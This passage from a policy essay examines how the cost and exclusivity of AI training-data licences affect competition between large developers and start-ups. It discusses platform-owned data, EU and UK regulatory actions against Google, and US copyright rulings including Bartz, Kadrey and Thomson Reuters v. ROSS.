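Kandpal and Raffel then compared the cost with the revenue of ten companies. It exceeded a tenth of annual revenue for eight of them, including three for which it exceeded the full year's revenue. They conclude that only the wealthiest companies could still train state-of-the-art models if they had to pay for training data. Some of the ten have since become much larger. At Kandpal and Raffel's rate, 10 trillion tokens would cost about $16 billion, slightly less than the $16.8 billion of revenue that Mowshowitz reports for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. That cost would be 320 times the illustrative entrant's annual revenue.

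A text's licence price could be far lower than the cost of rewriting it, because the text already exists and its owner can license it to many developers. It could also be higher. A novel is worth $150 by Kandpal and Raffel's method, but HarperCollins charged $5,000 a title for a three-year licence. At that price, the 75 million books' worth of text in 10 trillion tokens would cost $375 billion. No developer would pay that much for ordinary web pages, but the total shows that licences cost little compared with computing only as long as developers can take most of their text for free.

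### Whether small developers can afford licences

Stratton, a former deputy general counsel of the Association of American Publishers, argues that developers can license everything they need from professional publishers. The association has about 110 members, and a licence with a single publisher could cover more than 100,000 titles. Licences with fifteen news groups would cover roughly 10% to 13% of the web addresses in three collections of web text. He says developers can afford the fees, citing the market values of the largest companies. He adds that internet radio and streaming services also once said they could not afford licences, but later bought them.

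Stratton's evidence on affordability concerns large companies. He quotes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which told the US Copyright Office that a multi-billion-dollar company might afford licences but smaller start-ups would be "shut out". Anthropic told the same office that only the best-resourced companies could afford them. Stratton treats both statements as admissions that big companies can pay, and dismisses the concern for start-ups as "unconvincing and misleading". Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic both had an interest in free data, but they could still be right. In response to the concern about small developers, Stratton mostly predicts that publishers will compete to serve them, and names three start-ups that want to broker such licences: Calliope Networks, Created by Humans and Human Native AI.

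Even obtaining the number of licences that Stratton considers manageable could be expensive for a small company. A deal with each of the 110 publishers and fifteen news groups means 125 contracts. If each contract required $100,000 of legal and engineering work, an illustrative figure, T would be $12.5 million. That is a quarter of the illustrative entrant's revenue, before any licence fees. The entrant would still lack permission for blogs, forums and everything else that Stratton leaves aside. Sag doubts that anyone could license the rest, arguing that such deals work only with large, concentrated rights holders.

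Some small developers may use the data without paying. Jing (2026), in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, argues that rights holders have little reason to sue them. Suing a four-person start-up over training data costs a rights holder about as much as suing a frontier developer, and the start-up would go bankrupt before it paid any damages. Nearly all the defendants so far have been well-funded companies, which fits this argument. If Jing is right, F is close to zero for many newcomers, whatever the law requires.

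The legal-research start-up ROSS Intelligence is an exception. It trained its tool on the summaries that Thomson Reuters adds to court decisions, and Thomson Reuters sued. The case forced ROSS out of business before the courts had settled the main copyright questions, according to *Copyright Kills Competition*, an article by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, republished on Techdirt. Because the two companies competed, Thomson Reuters had something to gain from the lawsuit besides damages.

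A start-up that nobody sues at first may also become worth suing if it succeeds. Anthropic downloaded books from pirate sites instead of licensing them, and in 2025, when it could afford to, it agreed to pay about $1.5 billion. For companies like that, going without licences postpones the cost until they have revenue to cover it. Jing warns that this delay could end if rights holders form collective bodies, which could cheaply bring standardised claims against many small developers.

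### Starting from an open-weight model

Many new companies avoid most of these costs by adapting an existing model instead of training one from scratch. They download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that training produced, and train it a little more, which is called fine-tuning. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* estimates that the computing for this costs around $10,000, a thousandth of the cost of starting from scratch. The original developer has already collected and copied the enormous body of text used in the first stage of training, called pretraining, so the newcomer needs licences only for the specialised data it adds. A newcomer whose assistant answers questions about the news may also need licences for retrieval.

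a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, a paper from Andreessen Horowitz, argues that open releases expand access and make companies less dependent on a few large platforms. They do make it much easier to launch a product, but they do not add to the number of companies that can train a frontier model. A business built on someone else's weights also depends on that developer to keep publishing new ones. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, warn that technology giants can use openness to entrench their own power.

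Licence fees could still affect these companies through the developers whose models they use. A developer that gives its model away has few sales over which to spread a flat fee, so high fees might lead it to stop publishing weights or stop training models. It would owe little if the fee were a percentage of revenue, but rights holders might then refuse to license their data for a model that anyone can copy for free.

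## Exclusive access to data and the shutting out of rivals

A newcomer may be able to raise the money for a high licence fee, but it cannot buy data that is licensed exclusively to a rival. In an essay for ProMarket, the legal scholar Kristelia García argues that OpenAI and other large developers are using exclusive licences to build "data moats" that start-ups cannot cross. But exclusivity alone does not shut rivals out, because foreclosure takes four steps and all of them must succeed.

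### The conditions for foreclosure

To shut out rivals, a developer first needs a contract that stops the data's owner from supplying them for the use they need, and for long enough to affect competition. If the contract covers only training, rivals can still buy the same articles for retrieval. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, worries a great deal about the power of large developers, but *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) found from public information that exclusivity between content providers and AI developers is "extraordinarily rare".

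To be shut out, rivals must lack both the data and a good substitute. García thinks archives from before about 2022 are especially valuable because they contain little AI-generated text. Models trained mostly on the output of other models can deteriorate, an effect researchers call model collapse. Nobody can make more of this older text, but a great deal of it exists, and it has many owners. A developer that cannot buy The Wall Street Journal's archive can try other newspapers. Radsch adds that many publishers' and cultural archives have not been digitised yet, so the supply of usable text can still grow.

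The loss must also make rivals' products worse in ways customers care about. A chatbot could lack one publisher's archive and still be the best at writing software.

Finally, the exclusivity has to be worth its price. An owner that turns other buyers away loses what they would have paid, and will want at least that much in compensation. Exclusivity therefore pays only if

**G > R**

where G is the extra profit the developer expects from having weaker rivals, and R is the income that owners give up by refusing those rivals.

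Meta's agreement with News Corp, worth up to $50 million a year, gives an idea of how much income a publisher would give up by refusing to license to a rival. To prevent the deal, OpenAI would have had to roughly double the $50 million a year it was already paying News Corp. Meta could then have gone to other publishers, so OpenAI would have needed them to refuse Meta too. If twenty publishers each had an offer like Meta's, compensating them would cost $1 billion a year, about 8% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Google and Anthropic would also gain from a weaker Meta, without paying anything.

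Shutting out a start-up would be far cheaper. At a fee of 1% of revenue, an owner that refused the illustrative entrant would lose only $500,000 a year, which a frontier developer could easily match. Matching it for thirty owners would cost $15 million a year, which would be worth paying only if the entrant were likely enough to become a serious competitor. A contract that barred only small buyers would also be awkward to defend in court. Still, on these figures, small developers seem to have more to fear from owners who sell to several large developers and don't pursue smaller buyers than from one large developer buying exclusive rights.

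Reddit is the closest known case. Radsch recounts that after its 2024 deal with Google, Reddit blocked other search engines' crawlers, and for a time Google was the only search engine with access to its posts. But Reddit had also sold access to OpenAI and wanted Microsoft to pay too, so its posts were for sale, at least to large companies. A small search engine that couldn't afford them was as badly off as if Google had bought exclusive rights.

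### Softer ways to favour one buyer

A contract can put rivals at a disadvantage without barring them. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs." A company gains because its competitors' costs rise by more than its own.

One way is early access, where one developer gets new material before the others. An hour's lead makes no difference to training a model that takes months to build, but it could decide which chatbot people use on election night. Another way is volume discounts. Suppose a publisher charges $10 for every thousand articles a chatbot retrieves, but $2 to any buyer that retrieves 100 million a month. The large chatbot then pays a fifth as much per article as the small one. Some discount is ordinary business if large customers cost less to serve, but it is hard to tell how large a discount that justifies.

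Most-favoured-customer clauses, which promise a buyer that nobody else will get a lower price, may prevent newcomers from licensing data. A publisher that charges a frontier developer $50 million a year might be willing to license the same archive to a start-up for $500,000. But if the frontier developer's contract contained such a clause, the publisher would then have to cut that developer's price to $500,000 too. It would lose $49.5 million a year to gain $500,000, so it would turn the start-up away. The clause avoids this problem if it compares prices only among buyers of similar size, or compares them as percentages of each buyer's revenue.

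Large developers can also pay partly in their own products. García points out that privileged access to cutting-edge AI tools makes a deal more attractive to a large content owner, and that start-ups usually cannot offer it. Paying in credits can also be cheaper than paying in cash. If $10 million of credits costs the developer $4 million in computing (an illustrative figure), a start-up bidding in cash has to pay $10 million to match the offer.

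Radsch groups such payments under "functional exclusivity", along with licences tied to one company's cloud and non-disclosure terms that stop sellers from comparing offers. Radsch suggests that OpenAI's deals may have tied publishers to Microsoft's cloud, since Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. If so, other cloud companies lost some customers, but the deals did not stop other AI developers from getting the articles. The pricing clauses could do more to keep content from rivals, but so many contracts are confidential that nobody outside the industry can say how common these clauses are.

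### The "digital enclosure loop"

García argues more broadly that exclusive licences are self-reinforcing. In the example, a streaming company makes its own programmes and has an AI developer as a partner. Keeping its films and series exclusive draws in subscribers, and the company records what they watch. The partner trains on both the programmes and the viewing records, and produces better recommendations, subtitles and translations, perhaps even new programmes. These attract more subscribers, which gives the company more viewing records. Eventually, a handful of "content–AI partners" could dominate both streaming and AI.

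The known deals do not fit this account well. García describes OpenAI's licences with Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp as exclusive, along with Amazon's licence with The New York Times. But all four sellers have also dealt with at least one other large developer.

The second half of the loop also lacks evidence. It depends on records of audience behaviour, but the reported terms of the big licences cover articles, posts and recordings. OpenAI gets News Corp's journalism, and nothing made public indicates that it also gets data on what News Corp's subscribers read. Such data is most useful for making recommendations, which is a small part of what a general-purpose model does. García's example is Netflix, whose recommendations have long been seen as an advantage, but the exclusive AI partnership in that example is hypothetical.

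The loop makes more sense when one company owns both the platform and the model, because it needs no exclusive licence and already has the audience data. García's examples of integration between content, data and AI are of this kind: Meta's $14 billion investment in the data-labelling company Scale AI, and the acquisition of Twitter, now X, by Elon Musk's xAI.

### Data that platforms own

Google owns the largest store of video that no competitor can license in the ordinary way. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, often with descriptions and transcripts that make it more useful for training. According to the European Commission's December 2025 press release, *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, anyone who uploads a video must let Google use it for purposes that include training AI models, and Google does not pay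 for this. The press release also states that YouTube's policies forbid rival developers to train on the same videos.

X shared its users' posts with xAI to train Grok, while it restricted other companies' use of them for AI training and limited access to its data interface. Meta has trained on billions of public posts and images from Facebook and Instagram, in more than 100 languages. Microsoft has used material from LinkedIn and controls GitHub, one of the world's largest collections of code. Radsch compares Microsoft's position to holding a proprietary licence that shuts out rival developers. Reddit, which has no frontier model, sells its posts to several developers. This contrast suggests that platforms become less willing to sell their data once they have a model to protect, but four or five companies are too few to establish that.

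Google's search crawler gives it a different advantage. A newspaper can block OpenAI's crawler and hold out for a fee, since AI services send it hardly any readers, but if it blocks Google's crawler, it disappears from search. Google already offered a setting, Google-Extended, that keeps pages out of its AI products outside search, but publishers could not refuse AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, without risking their visibility in search. Google has therefore been able to use for free what its competitors increasingly pay for, and this advantage grows as publishers charge other developers more. The scale of Google's crawling is also hard to match. Its main crawler accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, according to a figure cited in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority.

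Radsch calls the combined effect "layered data power". The layers are the data a company generates through its own products, the data it licenses, the data it collects from the open web, and the synthetic data it makes with its models. A company can draw power from them by holding large stocks of data, by setting the terms on which others get data, and by learning from people's use of its products. Google does all three, since it has years of search queries, decides what publishers must accept to appear in search, and sees what people click on after reading an AI Overview.

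In this account, licensed data is an "amplifier" of a company's existing advantages. Radsch concludes that access to other people's data is unlikely to be decisive as long as licences remain non-exclusive. Synthetic data cannot replace the other three kinds of data, because its quality depends on the model that produces it, and so on those other kinds. Large companies can also promise to cover business customers' costs if someone sues them for copyright infringement over an AI product, as Microsoft and Google have done, but a start-up cannot credibly do so.

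The framework describes how advantages might accumulate but doesn't measure them. Radsch acknowledges that other scholars doubt whether data leads to dominance in AI, because much proprietary data has substitutes. According to research that Radsch cites, dominance is more likely when a product learns both from all its users, which improves it for everybody, and from each individual user, which gives that person a reason to stay.

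Owning a platform excludes rivals more effectively than licensing its data, judged by the conditions for foreclosure. An owner needs no exclusivity clause and has no seller to compensate. It gives up only the licence fees that rivals would have paid, and Reddit's $60 million a year from Google suggests these are small compared with a frontier developer's revenue. The exclusion also lasts as long as the company owns the platform, rather than the two or five years of a licence. Rivals would also find it harder to replace YouTube than a newspaper.

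The argument that exclusive data shuts out rivals is weakest on whether their products suffer. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier without owning a social network, a video platform or a major search engine, so a developer doesn't need to own one to build a leading language model. Google's YouTube videos might matter more for models that generate or interpret video. A ban on training in a website's terms also excludes rivals only to the extent that the website enforces it. In 2024, YouTube's chief executive publicly warned OpenAI that training on YouTube videos would break the site's rules.

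### How competition law treats access to content

Competition law does not require developers to share good data. In the EU, the relevant rule forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. Exclusive contracts can be unlawful even if neither party is dominant, but generally only when they close off a substantial part of a market. No known content licence comes close to doing that.

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), in *Groundhog Day for Publishers*, argues that most complaints about AI and publishers are really about copyright. It gives three examples in which publishers may lose readers but antitrust law offers them little help. In the first, Google licenses content from only a few publishers, which it is generally free to do. In the second, a new AI company without market power publishes summaries of the news. In the third, Google offers its summaries only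 through a separate product such as Gemini, in a market it does not dominate.

ICLE sees a stronger case in the treatment of rival AI companies. Google has long dominated search, and it puts AI Overviews at the top of its results, where they reach more than 2.5 billion people a month. Rival assistants have no comparable way to reach users, so the placement may keep people from trying them. ICLE wants authorities to examine this placement and to let courts and legislatures decide who must pay for content.

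This argument is persuasive about selective licences, but it does not cover small developers. If several large companies each sign non-exclusive deals at prices a start-up cannot pay, the start-up may be shut out even though nobody has broken competition law. The two kinds of complaint also overlap more than ICLE suggests. When Google uses publishers' pages for free because the publishers depend on its search engine, the publishers lose money and rival developers face higher costs than Google does.

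The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and YouTube creators, and whether it gives itself privileged access to their content at the expense of rival developers. The investigation has no legal deadline. In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's plan to let them opt out of AI search without losing their ranking, and their answers could decide the outcome, according to The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). The reported questions are about search and do not cover YouTube, where rival developers are most directly excluded.

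The case was still open in late October, when five French publishers' groups added a complaint about AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, notes that their public statement contains no traffic figures and that fines in the investigation can reach 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue. France's competition authority had already penalised Google in 2024 over Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, partly because publishers had no technical way to keep their content out of Bard without affecting how it appeared in other Google products.

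The EU has moved faster under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes standing duties on the largest platforms. *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (Southern, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU ordered Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines, and that AI chatbots that search the web are also eligible. Recipients get daily records for five years at prices based on cost. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google tried and failed to have more than 90% of unique queries removed from the data. The order is the clearest example so far of a regulator opening platform-owned data to AI developers, though it covers what people search for and not YouTube's videos or publishers' articles.

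The same month, the European Commission found in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) that Google ranks its own services, such as flight and shopping search, more favourably than others, and fined it €460 million. The finding does not cover AI Overviews (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*), so the concern that ICLE considers strongest remains undecided in the EU.

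Britain has gone further on publishers' content. On 3 June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers opt out of having pages it collected for search used in its AI, including for training, fine-tuning and grounding. Google may not demote publishers that opt out, or pay someone else to crawl their pages instead. One aim is to give Google and its competitors more equal access to publishers' content. If many publishers opt out, Google will have to buy licences as other developers do. That would narrow Google's advantage but would not make licences cheaper for start-ups.

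Google objected that parts of the proposal might restrict it more heavily than its close AI rivals. The CMA replied that the rules address Google's position in search. It did not require a separate crawler for AI, which several publishers wanted, because it expected better controls to cost much less. The order also favours Google by not requiring it to remove material its models have already absorbed, and by letting it keep using open datasets that contain opted-out pages. Some publishers say AI Overviews are now so prominent that they would lose too much by opting out.

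On the separate matter of payment, the CMA had planned in January to wait 12 months before deciding whether to act on fair terms for publishers, according to its *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026). By June, after Google had announced further AI changes to search, the CMA was prepared to start that work sooner if needed. Two weeks after the publisher order, it required Google to rank ordinary search results without discrimination, including within AI features, according to its *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026). The Knight Georgetown Institute's *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026), which responded to the draft rules, predicted only marginal changes in search companies' market shares.

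In the main US judgment so far, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in search, above all through agreements that made it the default search engine. The final remedies judgment came in December 2025. Radsch objects that the remedies concentrate on those agreements. Google can still use the data it gathered during the monopoly to improve its AI, even if competitors get better access to its search index. The government sued in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, which supports García's complaint that antitrust litigation moves too slowly to protect new AI companies.

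## How paying for licences can change the law for everyone else

A non-exclusive licence leaves the seller free to deal with every other developer, so competition authorities have little reason to object to it. But it could hurt developers that never sign one by changing what copyright law requires of them. Lemley and Noti-Victor (2025), in *Anticompetitive Acquiescence*, argue that when large developers pay for training data, courts become more likely to decide that everyone must pay. They say a company acquiesces when it accepts a worse outcome than it could have got from a court or regulator. The company may still benefit if its competitors suffer more. They describe nearly a dozen kinds of acquiescence, including generic drug makers agreeing not to invalidate a patent and social media companies asking Congress to regulate them.

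Lemley also represents Anthropic and Stability AI in pending copyright cases and used to represent Meta, according to the disclosure in a shorter essay he wrote with Noti-Victor for ProMarket. The theory puts large developers in a bad light, which does not help those clients. They would benefit, however, if judges gave licensing deals little weight when deciding whether training is fair use, which is one of the proposed remedies.

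### From a private payment to a legal requirement

Suppose a large developer pays a newspaper for the right to train on articles that it might have been able to use for free under fair use. The payment is evidence of a market for such rights. When another newspaper sues another developer, it can cite that market and argue that the defendant's copying cost it a licence fee. Market harm is one of the four fair use factors, so a judge who accepts the argument will count it against the defendant. Fair use then becomes a weaker defence for all developers, including those that have never bought a licence. A company that enters later has to buy licences before it trains or take a larger risk in court.

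Lost licence fees matter so much because copyright owners find it hard to show the usual market harm, which is that the copy took sales from the original. Models rarely produce text that closely resembles a particular work they trained on. Lemley and Noti-Victor also consider market harm the most important of the four fair use factors, since the Supreme Court has recently given less weight to the purpose of the copying.

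A developer that buys a licence weakens its own defence too. Lemley and Noti-Victor counted more than 40 pending lawsuits over training in 2025. US law sets minimum damages of $750 for each work infringed, if the owner registered it in time. Image models train on about two billion pictures, so the minimum would be $1.5 trillion if every picture qualified. Lemley and Noti-Victor consider that total essentially impossible because owners register so few works, but still expect possible damages to run to many billions of dollars.

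They suggest that a large company might accept this risk because it can afford continuing fees more easily than a start-up can. It has also already built its early models without paying. A court or settlement could make it pay for that later, but by then it would have the revenue, and owners eager to settle might accept a low price.

Lemley and Noti-Victor give an example from music of payments turning into law. Streaming services pay songwriters and publishers one royalty for publicly performing a song and another, called a "mechanical" royalty, for copying it, though both arguably cover the same stream. The services paid both for almost a decade without objecting. In 2018 Congress made the mechanical royalty mandatory in the Music Modernization Act, and Lemley and Noti-Victor think the years of payment made this uncontroversial.

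The example is good evidence that an industry's habits can become legal obligations, but weaker evidence that this harms newcomers, because the Act also created a blanket licence that any streaming service can use. A start-up that needs a newspaper's archive has no such option. A legislature also made the change in that example, whereas the AI argument depends on how judges treat licence fees that a copyright owner never received.

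### Why lost licence fees are a circular kind of harm

A copyright owner loses a licence fee only if the developer needed permission, which is what the court is trying to decide. If lost fees always counted as market harm, the owner could show harm in every fair use case by saying that it would have charged. If they count only where licences are on sale, the same copying can be lawful one year and unlawful the next because someone has started selling licences. Lemley and Noti-Victor object that fair use would then cover only copying that is too troublesome to license, however valuable other uses might be to the public.

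The leading precedent for counting lost licence fees is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*. Researchers at the oil company Texaco photocopied articles from scientific journals for their files, and the case centred on eight articles that one chemist had copied. Publishers had by then set up the Copyright Clearance Center, which sold permission to photocopy. In 1994 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, treated the unpaid fees as market harm and ruled against Texaco.

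The majority tried to avoid circularity by counting only licence fees from markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. It also considered copying less fair when there was an easy way to pay. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that a proper market for these licences would exist only if the court first rejected Texaco's fair use defence. The majority's limit would do little to protect an AI developer, because every new deal makes a market for training licences look more likely to develop.

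The Google Books case ended differently in the same court. Google scanned millions of library books to build a search tool that showed short extracts, and authors and publishers sued in 2005. The two sides later agreed on a settlement that would have let Google sell access to many of the books and share the income. A judge rejected it in 2011, partly because it would have given Google an advantage over competitors, especially with books whose copyright owners nobody could find. In 2015 the Second Circuit held that the scanning and the extracts were fair use.

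Lemley, who represented Google in that case, and Noti-Victor want courts to treat AI training as the court treated Google's search tool. The court found fair use even though the rejected settlement suggested that a licensing scheme was feasible, because the tool was transformative and quite different from the ways owners normally sell books. Lemley and Noti-Victor also want judges to check whether settlements harm competitors who are not parties to the case, as the judge in Google Books did.

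The two decisions can be reconciled by looking at why each defendant copied. Texaco's chemist copied articles to read them, which is what journals sell them for, while Google copied books to make them searchable. How much weight courts give a licensing market therefore seems to depend on how transformative the copying is. If judges regard AI training as highly transformative, the 99 deals in Kelly's log should make little difference, but if they regard it as a new way of using articles for their original purpose, the deals could determine the outcome of a close case.

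Fifteen law professors argued in the ROSS appeal that this way of assessing market harm is not circular (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025, *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors*). Their argument has some merit, because a company that would readily have paid for a licence costs the owner money by copying without one. But a cautious buyer may pay for permission only because the law is unclear.

### What the judges decided in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

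In June 2025, federal trial judges in San Francisco issued the first two rulings on training large language models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use. He also approved of Anthropic buying and scanning printed books, but not of it keeping a library of books from pirate sites. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but stressed that the authors who sued had made the wrong arguments and produced too little evidence.

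Lemley and Noti-Victor attribute these results partly to the absence of a licensing market when authors began suing. But Judge Alsup assumed that a market for training licences could develop and held that copyright did not entitle the authors to it, and Judge Chhabria rejected the claim for lost training fees as circular. If other judges follow this reasoning, more licensing deals by OpenAI would not weaken a start-up's defence.

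Chhabria was more worried that models would flood the market with competing books, and he expected authors who could prove this to win in many cases. Alsup dismissed the idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing works. Under Chhabria's theory, newcomers could need licences even if no large developer had ever bought one, because the legal burden would come from what models can write.

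Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated books and settled for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. It is a poor benchmark for training itself, because it settles claims about pirated copies and gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

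Under Alsup's reasoning, a newcomer can buy a printed book, scan it and train on it. This costs the shop price plus scanning, instead of the $5,000 that HarperCollins charged for a licence. Scanning on Anthropic's scale is expensive, but it does not require a publisher's agreement. The newcomer would lose this option if another court ruled that every training copy requires a licence.

### *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*

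The first appeals court to rule on AI training reached the opposite result from Alsup and Chhabria, in a case about a much smaller company, ROSS Intelligence. ROSS built a legal search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which are free of copyright. It trained the search engine on about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with passages that answered it well or badly. The contractors who wrote the memos took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters's research service, Westlaw.

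Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence in 2020. Judge Stephanos Bibas at first left the question of market harm to a jury, but in February 2025 he decided it himself, against ROSS. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that he held ROSS had not produced enough evidence to rule out a potential market for training data. Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) quotes the judge's view that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough". Sag thinks Bibas was wrong to put market harm above the other fair use factors, but allows that the finding of harm may have been reasonable because ROSS meant to compete with Westlaw.

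Under Bibas's approach, a potential market is enough, so an owner can win on this factor before anyone has signed a deal. That is worse for newcomers than the approach Lemley and Noti-Victor fear, but it also makes their theory less important, because incumbents' payments change little. The payments also change little under Alsup's and Chhabria's approach, because those judges would not count lost training fees. They matter most if courts follow *Texaco* and ask how developed the market is.

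According to the law firm Baker Botts, Thomson Reuters argued on appeal that ROSS had harmed it by competing directly, interfering with its exclusive use of its own content to train AI, and damaging a potential licensing market. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that Thomson Reuters treated ROSS's payment to a contractor, made after Thomson Reuters had refused ROSS a licence, as evidence of such a market. The refusal matters for competition because, if the law requires a start-up to get a licence, an owner that competes with it may not be willing to sell one at any price.

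The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September 2026. Accounts of its reasoning differ. According to Mills, the court held that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. If so, the ruling would be a major victory for rights holders, and incumbents' licensing deals would weaken other developers' fair use defence by helping to show that such a market exists.

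The court described its own holding much more narrowly. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the three judges, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Her summary of the holding is that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that ROSS used them for a very similar purpose, hoping to become a direct competitor. It does not mention licensing. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a detailed account of the ruling, likewise attributes the finding of market harm to ROSS's building a substitute for Westlaw in Westlaw's own market. Mills's version therefore seems overstated, and the ruling is weak support for the idea that licensing deals are changing the law.

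Montgomery-Reeves noted that ROSS's AI was not generative, since it only returned passages from existing opinions and created no new text. The case is therefore not a verdict on chatbots, though press reports have also treated it as one. Lawyers still expect courts to test the reasoning in cases about generative AI soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

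The court's reasoning about purpose is the part most likely to affect those cases. ROSS argued that it used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to anyone. By Brinsa's account, the court focused instead on the finished product, which helped people find relevant law just as Westlaw did, and called the use barely transformative. A news publisher could make much the same argument against a chatbot that trains on its articles and then tells people the news. It would have more difficulty making that argument against a model that trains on the same articles and writes software. If courts adopt this approach, news and reference products could lose the fair use protection that Google Books received, and existing licences would then carry more weight.

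Lobby groups disagree about the ruling. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, presents it as a warning to the makers of generative models. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), by Authors Alliance, a group of authors that favours broad access to knowledge, calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. It also faults the court's treatment of "merger", the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

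### Whether anyone would sue a small developer

Jing, a former investigator at the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out in a July 2026 reply to Lemley and Noti-Victor that a strict rule burdens a small company only if someone sues it, wins and collects the money. The reply rests on the argument that start-ups are seldom worth suing.

Patent law offers a comparison. Some companies own patents without making anything, and earn money by suing companies that do. Research that Jing cites found that they prefer to sue businesses with plenty of cash, even when the cash has nothing to do with the patent. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's cash roughly doubled its odds of facing a lawsuit. Other patent owners pursue small businesses by sending thousands of nearly identical letters and settling for a few thousand dollars each. Copyright owners cannot yet sue AI developers so cheaply,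 because a lawsuit over training data requires experts, access to the developer's data and often years of argument.

Jing adds that lawsuits against small companies look bad. A newspaper that sues OpenAI can present itself as the victim of a much larger company, but it would look like the more powerful side if it sued a handful of engineers.

Jing's list of mostly well-funded defendants includes OpenAI, Google and other large companies, but also Stability AI, Midjourney, Suno and Udio. The last four are far smaller than Google, so a developer can become worth suing long before it reaches the frontier. A list of lawsuits also leaves out start-ups that bought a licence or dropped a product after a threatening letter.

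ROSS is a harder case for Jing. A rights holder has a financial reason to sue if

**pD + V > C**

where p is its chance of winning, D is what the defendant could actually pay, V is the value of anything else it gains from the lawsuit, and C is the cost of suing. Suppose a lawsuit costs $5 million, the chance of winning is one half, and the start-up has $1 million. The expected damages are only $500,000, so the lawsuit makes sense only if V is more than $4.5 million. A newspaper gains little else from suing a company that makes a coding assistant. Thomson Reuters was facing a competitor that advertised itself against Westlaw at similar prices and had already won over some law firms.

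ROSS shut down in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, four years before Bibas ruled against it and five years before the appeal. Jing had argued that nobody wants to set an important precedent against a company that folds mid-case, but Thomson Reuters did so two months after the reply appeared. A group of small, newer legal-research businesses, filing as Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025), supported ROSS in the appeal, evidently because they thought the precedent mattered to them. Jing's argument is therefore much stronger for start-ups that train on the work of companies in other industries than for those that want to replace the company whose work they copied.

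Even a start-up that nobody sues could suffer if investors fear that someone will. Jing argues that this fear should be small because sophisticated investors know how rarely copyright owners sue poor companies. Jing also expects courts to set any important precedent in cases against large defendants. The second point should do little to reassure newcomers, because a precedent set against OpenAI would apply to them too.

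The risk of a copyright suit can lower a start-up's value to venture investors even if only successful companies are sued. Most of the companies these investors back fail, so they depend on a few that become very valuable, which are also the ones worth suing. Suppose a start-up has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $1 billion and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value is $100 million. If success would also bring a $300 million copyright bill, the expected value falls to $70 million, even though there is a nine-in-ten chance that the start-up fails and is never sued.

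It is unclear how much this fear reduces investment. Investors kept putting money into Anthropic while authors were suing it, so a copyright claim does not necessarily deter them. But Anthropic already had a leading model and fast-growing revenue, and a new company would have to persuade investors to take the same legal risk without either.

### Whether developers are simply buying certainty

Large developers may simply be paying for licences because nobody knows how the courts will rule, and a licence removes the risk of a lawsuit from that seller. Lemley and Noti-Victor accept that the uncertainty is genuine and that anticompetitive intent is hard to prove. Harming competitors might be a welcome side effect of a deal the developer would have made anyway.

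Some doubt that developers buy licences only for legal certainty, because the same companies are fighting dozens of other lawsuits with much more at stake. But a developer cannot license everything it trains on, so it may reasonably pay the owners best able to sue and fight the rest. It may also pay owners who ask for an acceptable price and go to court against those who demand billions. Many deals also include access to the material, which fair use cannot provide. New deals are shifting towards retrieval, where a model looks up content to answer a query, and this makes them weaker evidence of a market for training rights.

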